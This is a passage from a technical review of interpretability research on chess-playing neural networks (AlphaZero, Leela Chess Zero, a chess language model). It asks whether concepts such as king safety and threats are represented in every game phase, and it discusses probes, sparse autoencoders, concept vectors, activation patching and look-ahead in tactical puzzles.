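If the phases need different knowledge, an engine might play better with a different network for each. Helfenstein and colleagues tested this with an AlphaZero-style engine that used the Lichess rules to choose between three networks. They trained each network only on positions from its own phase, taken from a database of games between players rated at least 2200. Together, the three networks were on average 122 Elo points stronger than a single network trained on all phases, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against it.

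The table shows how well each network predicted moves and results in test positions from each phase. Lower numbers are better. Nearly all of the score comes from predicting the human player's move, so it is a poor measure of how accurately the networks judge who is winning.

| Network | Openings | Middlegames | Endgames |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on all phases | 0.927 | 1.504 | 1.352 |
| Trained on openings | 0.917 | 2.403 | 3.243 |
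| Trained on middlegames | 1.606 | 1.437 | 1.549 |
| Trained on endgames | 2.010 | 1.661 | 1.259 |
| Trained on all phases, with endgames weighted four times as heavily | 0.934 | 1.504 | 1.286 |

The opening specialist does very badly in endgames, while the middlegame specialist performs much closer to the general network there. Some of what a network learns from middlegames evidently still helps in endgames. In matches, the middlegame and endgame specialists each brought a clear gain when used in place of the general network in their own phase. The opening specialist brought little or no gain, which the authors attribute partly to a lack of variety in its training positions.

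These gains don't show that a single network stores its concepts separately for each phase. Three networks have three times as many weights as one, although the engine runs only one of them at a time, so the extra capacity might explain the improvement. The specialists fail outside their own phase because nobody trained them on those positions. Helfenstein and colleagues measured predictions and playing strength but didn't probe for concepts. A general network could lose to the specialists and still encode king safety along the same direction in every phase.

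Some of their results even suggest that a single network shares knowledge between phases. When they halved the training data, the three specialists went from 117 Elo points ahead of the general network to 110 points behind it. With less data, each specialist trains on too few positions, while the general network can still learn from the other two phases, which only helps if it reuses what it learns there. Training from scratch by self-play gave a similar result. Specialists trained only on their own phase ended about 100 points behind the general network after ten updates, while those trained first on all phases and then on their own finished more than 100 points ahead.

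The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Giving endgames four times the weight in training improved the network's endgame score from 1.352 to 1.286, while its middlegame score stayed the same and its opening score hardly changed. A single network can therefore get better at endgames without getting noticeably worse at the other phases, so the phases don't seem to compete strongly for its capacity.

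Probing the three specialists for the same concepts would address the question of encoding more directly. The endgame network has never trained on a position with more than six pieces besides kings and pawns. If a probe could read king safety from it in crowded middlegames better than from the raw board or an untrained network, then learning to play endgames would be enough to produce the concept, without practice at defending the king against a full-scale attack.

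## Do parts of the network respond only where a concept applies?

A probe's score describes a set of positions, whereas a feature has a value in each position, and that value is often exactly zero. If a feature seems to respond to pins, we can check by measuring its precision and recall. Precision is the share of positions where the feature is active that contain a pin, so it is high when the feature responds only where the concept applies. Recall is the share of positions with a pin where the feature is active, so it is high when the feature responds wherever the concept applies.

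Researchers have found many features in chess networks that look selective. The concept they have measured best is which piece stands on which square. The individual features for this concept are selective, even though a probe can decode it on almost every board.

### Single activations in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for the pieces that go with individual activations in AlphaZero. For an activation z and an input number x, such as 1 if a pawn stands on e3 and 0 otherwise, they calculated the covariance:

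cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z] E[x]

E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. A positive covariance means the activation tends to be higher when the pawn is there. The team drew the positive values for all pieces and squares on a single board.

The authors began with the first fifteen of the 256 activations that align with the e4 square, an arbitrary choice. In the first layer, one of these units responds to pawns on d3, e3 and f3 when the two squares in front of each pawn are empty. The authors write that this pattern occurs mainly in certain openings and almost never in middlegames or endgames. The filter covers only the nine squares centred on e4, but the picture also shows rooks on a1 and a8 because the rooks are usually still in their corners when the pawns stand this way.

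The network applies the same weights to every board, so this unit can respond to the pawn pattern at any stage of the game. It is active almost only in openings because the pattern is rare outside those openings. The network also applies the same filters at every square, so the corresponding unit for g3 should respond to pawns on f2, g2 and h2 with nothing in front of them. This is the usual shelter of a castled king, and it often lasts into the endgame. Researchers who looked at only one square might therefore call this an opening feature if they chose e4 or a king-safety feature if they chose g3.

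Another of the fifteen units responds in all 20 blocks to opposing pawns in the centre. Each block adds its results to the numbers it received, so an activation can pass through almost unchanged. But a third unit's response changes from an enemy bishop on a central light square to an enemy pawn on e4, and in the last blocks to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

Piece locations, like material in Stockfish's network, do little to distinguish between the two views. McGrath and colleagues point out that the policy head has to assign probability to legal moves, so the network needs the locations of the pieces through to its final layers in every position.

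Covariance also can't show whether a unit is ever off. A unit that rises from 0 to 1 when the pattern appears has the same covariance as one that rises from 5 to 6. To tell them apart, we would need their activations on boards with and without the pattern.

### Maps of possible moves and attacked squares

McGrath and colleagues also used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for patterns across many activations at once. They treated each square of each board as a list of 256 numbers, none of them negative, and approximated it as a weighted sum of 36 fixed lists, or factors:

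z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

Here z contains the activations for one square. The factors f are the same for all squares and positions, while the weights ω differ. For each block, the team fitted both to 10,000 random positions by minimising the squared error. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, so contributions can't cancel out, and a weight of zero means the factor contributes nothing on that square. Drawing one factor's 64 weights on the board gives a map of where that factor contributes.

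Some of the maps are easy to read. In the first block, one factor marks squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Later blocks add the longer moves. A factor in the third block counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which McGrath and colleagues think is useful for working out exchanges. Another factor seems to rate the player's own moves, and it has a high weight on the square of an undefended enemy queen.

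The count of enemy pieces is the closest of these to king safety, since adding up its weights around the king would give a rough measure of danger. It is zero on many squares, but it is active somewhere on the board in almost every position because enemy pieces can almost always move. This suggests that AlphaZero computes information it could use to assess king danger early on, whether or not the king is in danger.

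The evidence for these interpretations is informal, however. The team displayed the factors on 50 random positions and reports that the interpretations hold in most of them. They consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. We don't know what the exceptions have in common. If a factor stopped working in one kind of position, those positions would be among the exceptions.

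The paper doesn't count how many of the 720 factors (36 in each of 20 blocks) remain unexplained, but it says that most of those in the later layers do. The authors suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, that activations may no longer line up with the squares, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without the earlier ones. This gap matters for our question because the later blocks are where we would most expect the network to drop information that doesn't affect the move. The method may also miss selective features. A pattern that occurs on few boards adds little to the total squared error, so using the 36 factors for common patterns improves the fit more.

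### Sparse autoencoders and the pieces on the board

A sparse autoencoder has room for rare patterns because it can have many more features than the layer has activations. It is a small network that researchers train separately, after the chess network is finished. It converts the activations x into features f, then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the features. The second term penalizes active features, so only a few are active for any one position.

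In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess model and over 500 more on an Othello model. The chess model is a language model, not an engine like AlphaZero, and was trained to continue the written moves of 16 million human games from Lichess. Its input contains only moves, not the board position, but 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. The autoencoders convert the 512 activations after the chess model's sixth layer into 4,096 or 8,192 features.

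The team compared these features with yes/no properties of the board. The simplest are the 768 combinations of a piece type, a colour and a square, such as a white knight on f3. To compare a feature with a property, they counted it as "on" when

f(x) > t × (the feature's highest value in the data)

and tried cutoffs t from 0 to 0.9. They then calculated two scores. For coverage, they found the single feature and cutoff that best matched each property, measured by F1, and averaged the results over all properties. In terms of precision and recall,

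F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To reconstruct the board, they used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece stood on a square whenever at least one of the features found for that property was on.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
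| Best autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 shows that features do better together than alone. If a feature has a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.48, its recall is only about 0.32. It would be right nearly every time it was on but miss about two thirds of the boards where the piece stands on that square. One reason, according to the paper, is that some features respond to a common arrangement of several pieces, so they reliably indicate each of those pieces but are off when the same piece is part of another arrangement.

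For piece locations, many features respond only where the property holds, and typically in only some of those positions. Yet the probe's score of 0.98 shows that the layer contains the location of almost every piece on almost every board, so we can't infer from a selective feature that the network encodes the concept selectively.

Karvonen and colleagues also found features for tactical concepts. One, with a precision above 0.95, responds to immediate threats by a rook anywhere on the board. Another responds when a player can block a diagonal check with a piece that then becomes pinned. Coverage varied greatly across their list of strategic properties. Many other features reflect only the written text, such as the presence of a particular symbol.

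A pin feature with high precision doesn't show whether the network encodes pins only where they matter, because the property is only whether the board has a pin. As with the concepts in Maia-2, testing this requires boards where the pin has nothing to do with the best move. If the feature is as active on those boards as on boards where the pin decides the game, that would be evidence against selective encoding.

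### Features that separate good lines from bad ones

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, comes closer to what matters for play. He took positions from Leela's search and followed two lines from each, one that the search preferred and one that it judged worse. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position in one of the lines. Its features fall into two groups. The c-features should describe what the two lines have in common, and the d-features should describe what differs. An extra penalty enforces this:

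Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺ × d⁻

The plus sign marks the good line and the minus sign the bad one. The first sum is zero when the c-features are the same in both lines. The second is zero when every d-feature is off in at least one line. Training therefore pushes the d-features to be selective, so we learn little about Leela from finding that they are selective. We need to know whether they correspond to anything the network uses to prefer one line over another.

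The results so far are modest. A linear probe for telling good lines from bad ones had an F1 of 0.537 with the c-features and 0.566 with the d-features, where guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common. These scores come from the paper's table, although its text reports that the c-features did better. More d-features than c-features (119 versus 58) were active in over 10% of the samples, which Poupart takes as a sign that the d-features are too general. Another 153 c-features were active in less than 0.1% of the samples, and he found that some c-features had merely memorised particular lines.

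These percentages are shares of squares, because Poupart treats each square as a separate sample when inspecting a feature. A feature active on 1% of squares, and never on more than one square at a time, would be active somewhere on 64% of boards. A feature that is active on few squares can therefore be active in most positions.

Poupart illustrates the method with two features that he says he cherry-picked. One seems to mark safe places for the king, and the other seems to mark threats by rooks. For each, he shows boards from the 16 samples that activated it most. He also warns that a feature can mean different things for White and Black, since Leela's input turns the board around when Black is to move. A feature might seem to switch off halfway through an attack only because it is the other player's turn.

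Two studies from 2026 use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Monroe and colleagues trained them on Leela's transformer and found many features for forks and pins. These features are usually most active on the squares involved. The team labelled the first 20 features in each layer, a fairer sample than a hand-picked one. They could not interpret some features from the positions alone, but could once they saw which squares activated them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also looks for features in the attention layers, which move information between squares. Its catalogue includes features for captures, for the squares a piece moves from and to, and for complex tactics.

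For that study, three chess players independently rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistently they activated and how complex they were. A consistency rating resembles precision because it depends on whether the positions that activate a feature have something in common. It can't show how often a fork feature stays off when there is a fork. To measure that, researchers would have to collect positions with forks and count how many activate the feature.

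### How Schut and colleagues find a concept vector

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared in 2023 and later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, takes a different route. To find the directions behind the scores for king safety, mobility and threats given earlier, Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept:

minimise Σ |vᵢ|, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every z⁺ and z⁻

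The vector v has one weight for each activation in the layer. The vectors z⁺ and z⁻ contain the layer's activations for a position with the concept and a position without it. The constraints require every position with the concept to get at least as high a reading as every position without it. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values leaves most weights at zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two positions with the concept give (2, 1) and (3, 5), and two without it give (1, 1) and (0, 5). The vector v = (1, 0) gives readings of 2 and 3 for the first pair and 1 and 0 for the second, so it meets all four constraints. It gives no weight to the second activation, which doesn't help separate the two pairs.

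The formula in the paper allows a trivial solution. If v is zero, every reading is zero, all the constraints hold, and the sum of the weights is as small as possible. A working version must rule this out, for example by requiring a difference of at least 1 between the two groups.

The example positions depend on the concept. For the presence of a piece, the team took 100 positions from grandmaster games and removed the piece from each to make the matching examples. Since the two boards are otherwise the same, a vector can't separate them by game phase alone. For Stockfish's terms, they calculated the values for 30,000 positions and treated the top 5% as containing the concept and the other 95% as lacking it. They also used puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection sorted by themes such as open files or knight outposts.

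For the puzzles, the constraints compare sequences of positions instead of single ones. AlphaZero's search supplies its chosen line and a worse alternative, and the chosen line must get the higher reading at every step. Schut and colleagues call these dynamic concepts. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they require the chosen line to get the lower reading instead. To find concepts that humans may not know, they applied the method to positions where the final AlphaZero and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves.

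### Testing the vectors

The first test measures how often the constraints hold on new positions. On average, they held in 95% to 99% of comparisons for pieces, depending on the layer, 90% to 92% for the puzzle themes, and 73% to 77% for Stockfish's terms. For pieces, ten examples were often enough to come close to the full result.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence AlphaZero's moves. They changed the activations on the puzzles to

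z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, α sets how much of the original is replaced, and β sets the length of the added vector. With the added vector, the policy head chose a correct move more often, and vectors that had done better in the first test helped more. The formula also shrinks the original activations, which might change some moves by itself. But that wouldn't easily explain why better vectors helped more, so the vector's direction probably mattered too.

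The amount of the vector added, β, had to be small. On the two themes the team used to choose β, the policy head scored 59.4 at β = 0.01 but only 40.3 at β = 2. This test is some evidence that AlphaZero uses the concepts in the puzzles, but in these positions the theme determines the right move. Adding the same vector in positions where the theme is irrelevant would show whether it affects moves only where the theme matters. If the moves in those positions stayed the same, the later parts of the network would have to be not using the concept there.

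The last test is whether others can learn a concept from examples. The team selected positions that matched a vector, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on the final version's moves in them, and checked whether it then chose the final version's moves in new positions that matched the vector. In the final study, four grandmasters solved puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's analysis of examples. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. This suggests that positions matching a vector have something in common. But each grandmaster solved only 36 to 48 puzzles and there was no control group, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice or easier puzzles.

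### The vectors assume that concepts come and go

The method needs positions with the concept and positions without it, so it can't take as its starting point that AlphaZero may encode the concept to some degree in every position. This division is natural when the concept is the presence of a piece, but it is artificial for mobility. A position at the 94th percentile counts as having no mobility and one at the 96th counts as having it, although their mobility values may be nearly equal.

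In the detailed results, for example, six concepts have exactly the same scores, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the four layers. These concepts are the endgame values of Stockfish's queens and space terms, for White, for Black and for the difference between them. The most likely explanation is that these values are always zero in Stockfish 8, as some endgame values are in later versions. The percentile rule would then have labelled the same positions as containing each concept, even though the concepts never vary. Scores below one half would not be surprising, because the labels would not reflect any real difference between positions.

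Schut and colleagues include game phase as a separate concept, and it scores 1.0 in all four layers. AlphaZero's activations therefore separate the boards with the most pieces from the rest almost perfectly. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that some of the near-perfect scores for one side's king safety or mobility come from recognising the phase.

Vectors with different labels can also respond to nearly the same positions. When the team studied how concepts relate, they removed 580 of 1,371 because of correlations above 0.99. Two researchers using different examples could therefore give different names to almost the same direction.

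The vectors themselves may not be selective. Once researchers have found v, they can calculate v · z for any position, and the result is a number rather than a yes or no. Researchers could test for selectivity by taking a vector for king safety, setting aside the top 5% of positions, and plotting v · z against Stockfish's king safety values for the rest. If AlphaZero encodes king safety everywhere, v · z should rise with those values across the whole range, but if it encodes king safety only in extreme cases, v · z should stay flat until near the cutoff. Comparing only positions with the same number of pieces would keep the phase of the game from producing the same slope.

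The authors suspect that AlphaZero uses concepts in different positions than humans would. They note that human players learn rules about what to consider in a given position, such as bringing the king to safety in the opening, and suggest that AlphaZero applies concepts more flexibly. If so, a feature may be active on boards where AlphaZero uses the concept but a human would call it irrelevant. A measure of relevance based on human opinion would count these cases as errors.

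### When the cutoff creates the selectivity

A feature can look selective because of the cutoff above which we count it as on. Suppose its activation equals king danger on a scale from 0 to 10. With a cutoff of 0.2 of the maximum, the feature counts as on only when the danger is above 2, so it appears not to represent a danger of 1 or 2 even though it does. In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues the best cutoff was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so this probably affected only weak activations. But they chose the cutoff to match a yes/no property, which works better for whether a knight is on f3 than for how much danger a king is in. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same rule for chess, again with yes/no properties.

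Looking only at the strongest activations has a similar effect. If the 16 boards that most activate a feature all show a king under attack, the feature may respond only to strong attacks, or it may respond to even the slightest weakness in any position. Showing boards from the whole range of activations, including zero, would distinguish these cases.

Sparse autoencoders also have a cutoff built into their training. Suppose a single feature represents a concept whose strength in the activations is a. With a squared error, the best value for the feature minimises

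(a − f)² + λf

The solution is f = a − λ/2 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. If λ is 2, a strength of 3 becomes 2, and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. The network may therefore represent a slight danger to the king even when the autoencoder's feature for it is 0. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the shrinking of strong activations with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features. Such a penalty still removes weak activations, because a feature stays active only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. A feature that is exactly 0 in the autoencoder can thus correspond to a weak signal in the network.

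### When many features share one concept

The other objection is that an autoencoder may divide a concept among several features, each covering only some of the positions. For example, a knight on f3 might have three features, one for each of three common pawn structures. If each feature has perfect precision and covers a third of the cases, each has an F1 of 0.5, but together they cover every case. Karvonen and colleagues measured something close to this for pieces, with 0.48 for the best single features and 0.85 for the combinations.

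King safety could easily be divided among several features in the same way. One feature might respond to a weak back rank, another to an open file next to the king, and a third to a king caught in the middle of the board in an endgame. A researcher who found only the first feature would see that it was inactive in most endgames and might conclude that the network had stopped representing king safety.

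The number of features affects this too. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096 on both coverage and board reconstruction, although the two sizes scored similarly on the usual measures of quality. The boundaries between features therefore depend partly on how many features the researcher chooses, not only on the chess network.

Comparing a single feature, a combination of features and a linear probe on the same positions helps avoid this mistake, as it did for the pieces. If a king-safety feature were inactive in endgames but the combination or the probe still worked, the inactivity would be little evidence of selective encoding. If all three failed on endgames where king safety varied as much as in middlegames, selective encoding would be a much better explanation, though the network could still encode the concept nonlinearly.

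## When does Leela Chess Zero compute threats, and when does it act on them?

Probes and sparse features show what information a layer contains, but not whether that information determines the move. Three studies of Leela's transformer come closer to answering this, either by interfering with the network or by reading a move from each of its layers. They focus more on concrete winning lines, such as a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, than on the scores from Stockfish's formulas. In some positions, Leela's middle layers compute the winning line, but the network plays a different move.

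### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where Leela probably has to consider future moves. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count each side's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third.

They compared Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with a chess network that has 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. To make the line predictable, they also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

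This selection changed the kind of position as well as the difficulty. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The share was 47% in the original set. The effects described below are stronger in these puzzles than in the others.

The results of Jenner and colleagues are evidence of look-ahead in hard tactical positions, most of which involve a sacrifice. According to a post about the work, the first experiments included easier puzzles, and the effects were noisy and often small. They became clearer after the team removed the puzzles that a small network could solve. Even then, the main effect didn't occur in every puzzle.

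Leela may compute future moves in an easy puzzle even if removing that information has only a small effect on its choice. When a simple rule of thumb leads to the same move, Leela may still choose it without the information. These experiments measure how much the choice depends on the information, not whether the information is present.

### Three tests of look-ahead

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, some layer should contain information about the rook move.

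The first test is activation patching, the method described earlier of copying one square's activations from an altered board into the run on the original puzzle. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred slightly altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They kept one where Leela no longer favoured the original solution but the small network's output hardly changed. The alteration should then matter mainly to a network that takes the whole line into account. The team patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

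log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In the example, the alteration is on h6. Copying the activations of h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, where the boards still differ mainly on that square. The square h4, where the rook will later move, becomes important in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight has to go, becomes important in the late layers. Over all the puzzles, patching the destination of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

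A drop of 1.88 in log odds lowers a probability of 90% only to 58%, so the correct move can remain Leela's first choice. A large effect therefore shows that the information contributes to the choice, but it doesn't show that Leela would choose a different move without it.

The second test removes connections between squares. Leela's attention heads pass information from one square to another, and each head has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often passes information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, though in most the effect was smaller. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero at once had much less effect.

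Other heads connect squares in the way that a particular piece moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, the team took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information leaving the square where it lands. They left the connection for the third move intact, so Leela could still represent the move but not easily work out its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

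The third test is a probe for the third move. It compares each square y with the square t where the first move lands:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations for the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of the test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Leela's activations therefore reveal the best move two turns ahead, at least in puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line. In a quiet position with several equally good continuations, the probe would have no single correct answer to predict.

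A commenter on the post objected that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves rather than a general method of looking ahead. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. The tests don't rule this out. Either way, Leela represents a future move, and its choice of move depends on that representation. But if Leela relies on memorised patterns, we have more reason to expect the representation only in positions that contain one of those patterns.

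### Look-ahead varies with the pattern of moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) groups the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. Each group's label has one digit per move, and moves that end on the same square share a digit. In group 112, for example, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. The table shows the results of patching one attention head at a time in three-move puzzles.

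| Pattern | What happens | Heads with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | All three moves end on one square | Two heads in layer 11 |
| 112 | The opponent captures the first piece, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that has just replied | None is strong |
| 123 | All three moves end on different squares | None is strong |

L12H12 is therefore not a general mechanism for look-ahead. Ablation tests, which set individual weights to zero, show that it also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, plays a similar role in some longer lines and responds more strongly when there is no checkmate. A researcher who tested only L12H12 might conclude that Leela stops looking ahead when no mate is available, when it may be using another head. Researchers could make the same mistake about a chess concept if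 a network encodes it along different directions in different phases of the game.

In longer puzzles, the effect of patching also depends on the pattern. Patching the destination of the fifth move has a strong effect in the pattern 11223 but hardly any in 11233. Cruz suggests that Leela applies the same mechanism at different distances, so an effect that appears for moves one to three in a given pattern should also appear for moves three to five, or five to seven. A probe predicts the seventh move, the player's fourth, better from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy is low.

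Probes can also find the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies has no clear effect when they differ from the squares of the player's own moves. Leela may encode the replies without using them, or patching may be a poor way to detect whether it uses them. Jenner and colleagues point out that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, since a player who overlooks the best defence still wants to attack.

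Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Leela therefore seems to process both continuations in a single pass, without the external search. When a line matches L12H12's pattern, the head passes on information about that line even if Leela ends up favoring a different move, so the computation doesn't depend on Leela acting on the result.

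### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens to such a line between the middle of the network and its output. They adapted the logit lens, a method for reading a prediction from an intermediate layer. The method takes the activations after that layer, leaves out what later layers would add, and passes the result to the policy head. Each layer in Leela also rescales the activations, so the team kept the later rescaling steps. This gives a probability for every legal move after each layer.

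To check that these probabilities are meaningful, the team made Leela's layers, numbered 0 to 14, play chess against one another. Each layer always played its most probable move.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| The input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| The final layer | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly improves in the middle layers and then rises quickly. The preferred move also changes between layers, and the correct move can be dropped and later restored even in a puzzle Leela solves. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour captures. The sacrifice is the top choice at layer 6, but a queen check replaces it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move leads at layer 12. The final layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

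These intermediate choices are partly a product of the method, because the network never plays a move from layer 9. Later layers may need to process its activations before the policy head can interpret them correctly. Other versions of the logit lens train a small converter to adapt the activations for the policy head, but training it to match the final output would hide the differences that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

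### The 8,648 forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, the correct move is Leela's top choice at an earlier layer but not in its output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They used filters similar to those of the earlier study and also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the preceding moves were on the board. Leela can therefore find the later moves, even though it doesn't choose the first one. The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and that pass similar filters.

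Forgotten puzzles are less common without the filters. Leela solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The published percentages imply that about 450 of the rest are forgotten and about 690 are not solved at any layer.

In the filtered set, 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, meaning the player is temporarily worse off in material than at the start. This share is high partly because of the filter, since the weaker network tends to miss sacrifices. In the general set, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones involve a sacrifice. In the filtered set, Leela chooses a quiet move 68.3% of the time, although most solutions start with a check, a capture or both.

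With so many layers, a correct move might rank first in one of them by chance. For example, an early layer biased toward captures will pick any solution that starts with a capture. The team therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same progression from the third move's square to the first move's. The probe identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones, though probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten set.

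The team counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. In 2,068 of these, the correct move was also the top choice at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 displaced the correct move from the top in 29.9% of those puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the other links in that head were cut. At least some of the correct choices at layer 13 therefore depended on information about the future move. The team regards 29.9% as a lower limit, because the information can also travel by other routes.

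### The threat and the output

In a forgotten puzzle, a probe can decode the winning line, and that line can affect the probability of the correct move without determining which move Leela plays. We might therefore expect the correct move if we relied on the probe, or conclude that Leela hadn't computed the threat if we looked only at the output.

The value head also fails to detect the win in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues report that it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. When they play the correct first move and run the network again, the figure for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. Leela can thus evaluate the position well after the move, but its evaluation before the move doesn't reflect the win.

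This agrees with what the policy head would do. For a player who follows the policy's probabilities, the value of a position should be roughly the average value after each move:

V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

In this formula, π(m) is the policy head's probability for move m, and each V is from the player's point of view. The formula gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct output of 21.6%. The value head seems to predict the result of the moves Leela is likely to play, rather than that of the best move.

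Leela's training might have taught it to avoid these sacrifices, in which case its output wouldn't show a failure to learn. To check, the team ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution. The team thinks Leela instead applies a preference for safe play that works well in ordinary games.

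### What the last layer adds

The last layer overrides many correct moves, but without it Leela would be about 600 Elo points weaker. Sandmann and colleagues also compared the policies from the final layer and layer 13 when the engine could search. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move. When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the policy's top move without looking ahead.

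| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 position | 8 positions | 800 positions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 97.8% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.97% |

The 0% and 100% in the first column follow from how the team defined the two groups. Because the puzzles were selected by whether the final layer solved them, that layer would look worse than layer 13 on one group and better on the other even if the two were equally good overall. The Elo ratings are a better guide to the final layer's overall strength because they come from complete games. A search of 800 positions corrects nearly all the errors, so a threat that doesn't affect a single pass's output may still affect the engine's move.

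### Measuring a layer's preference for king safety or threats

To find out what changes between the layers, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how each layer's moves would affect the concepts in Stockfish 8. Suppose move m leads from position s to position s′. The change in concept c is

Δc_m = c(s′) − c(s)

A layer's preference for the concept is the average change, weighted by the layer's probabilities for the moves:

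Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a sacrifice that reduces the safety of the player's king by 40 points and a quiet move that increases it by 10. If a middle layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 70%, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25. If the final layer gives it 20%, the preference is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 10 = 0. The preference rises by 25 points, but both layers might contain the same information about the king.

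The team focused on four concepts: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the layers favour such moves less and increasingly favour moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

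The four preferences end at similar values, so the late layers become more cautious without clearly putting safety first. The absolute values are also hard to compare. Many concepts are zero on boards without the relevant pieces, which pulls their averages towards zero by different amounts. (Sandmann and colleagues also confirm that the endgame values for queens and space are zero in every position, as the identical scores of Schut and colleagues suggested.)

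The shift could be a side effect of better play. A layer with a rating of about 1000 may choose many unsound attacks, and a stronger layer would avoid them even if it had no general preference for safety. To test whether such a preference causes Leela to reject the winning moves, the team had to change the preference.

### Steering against safety

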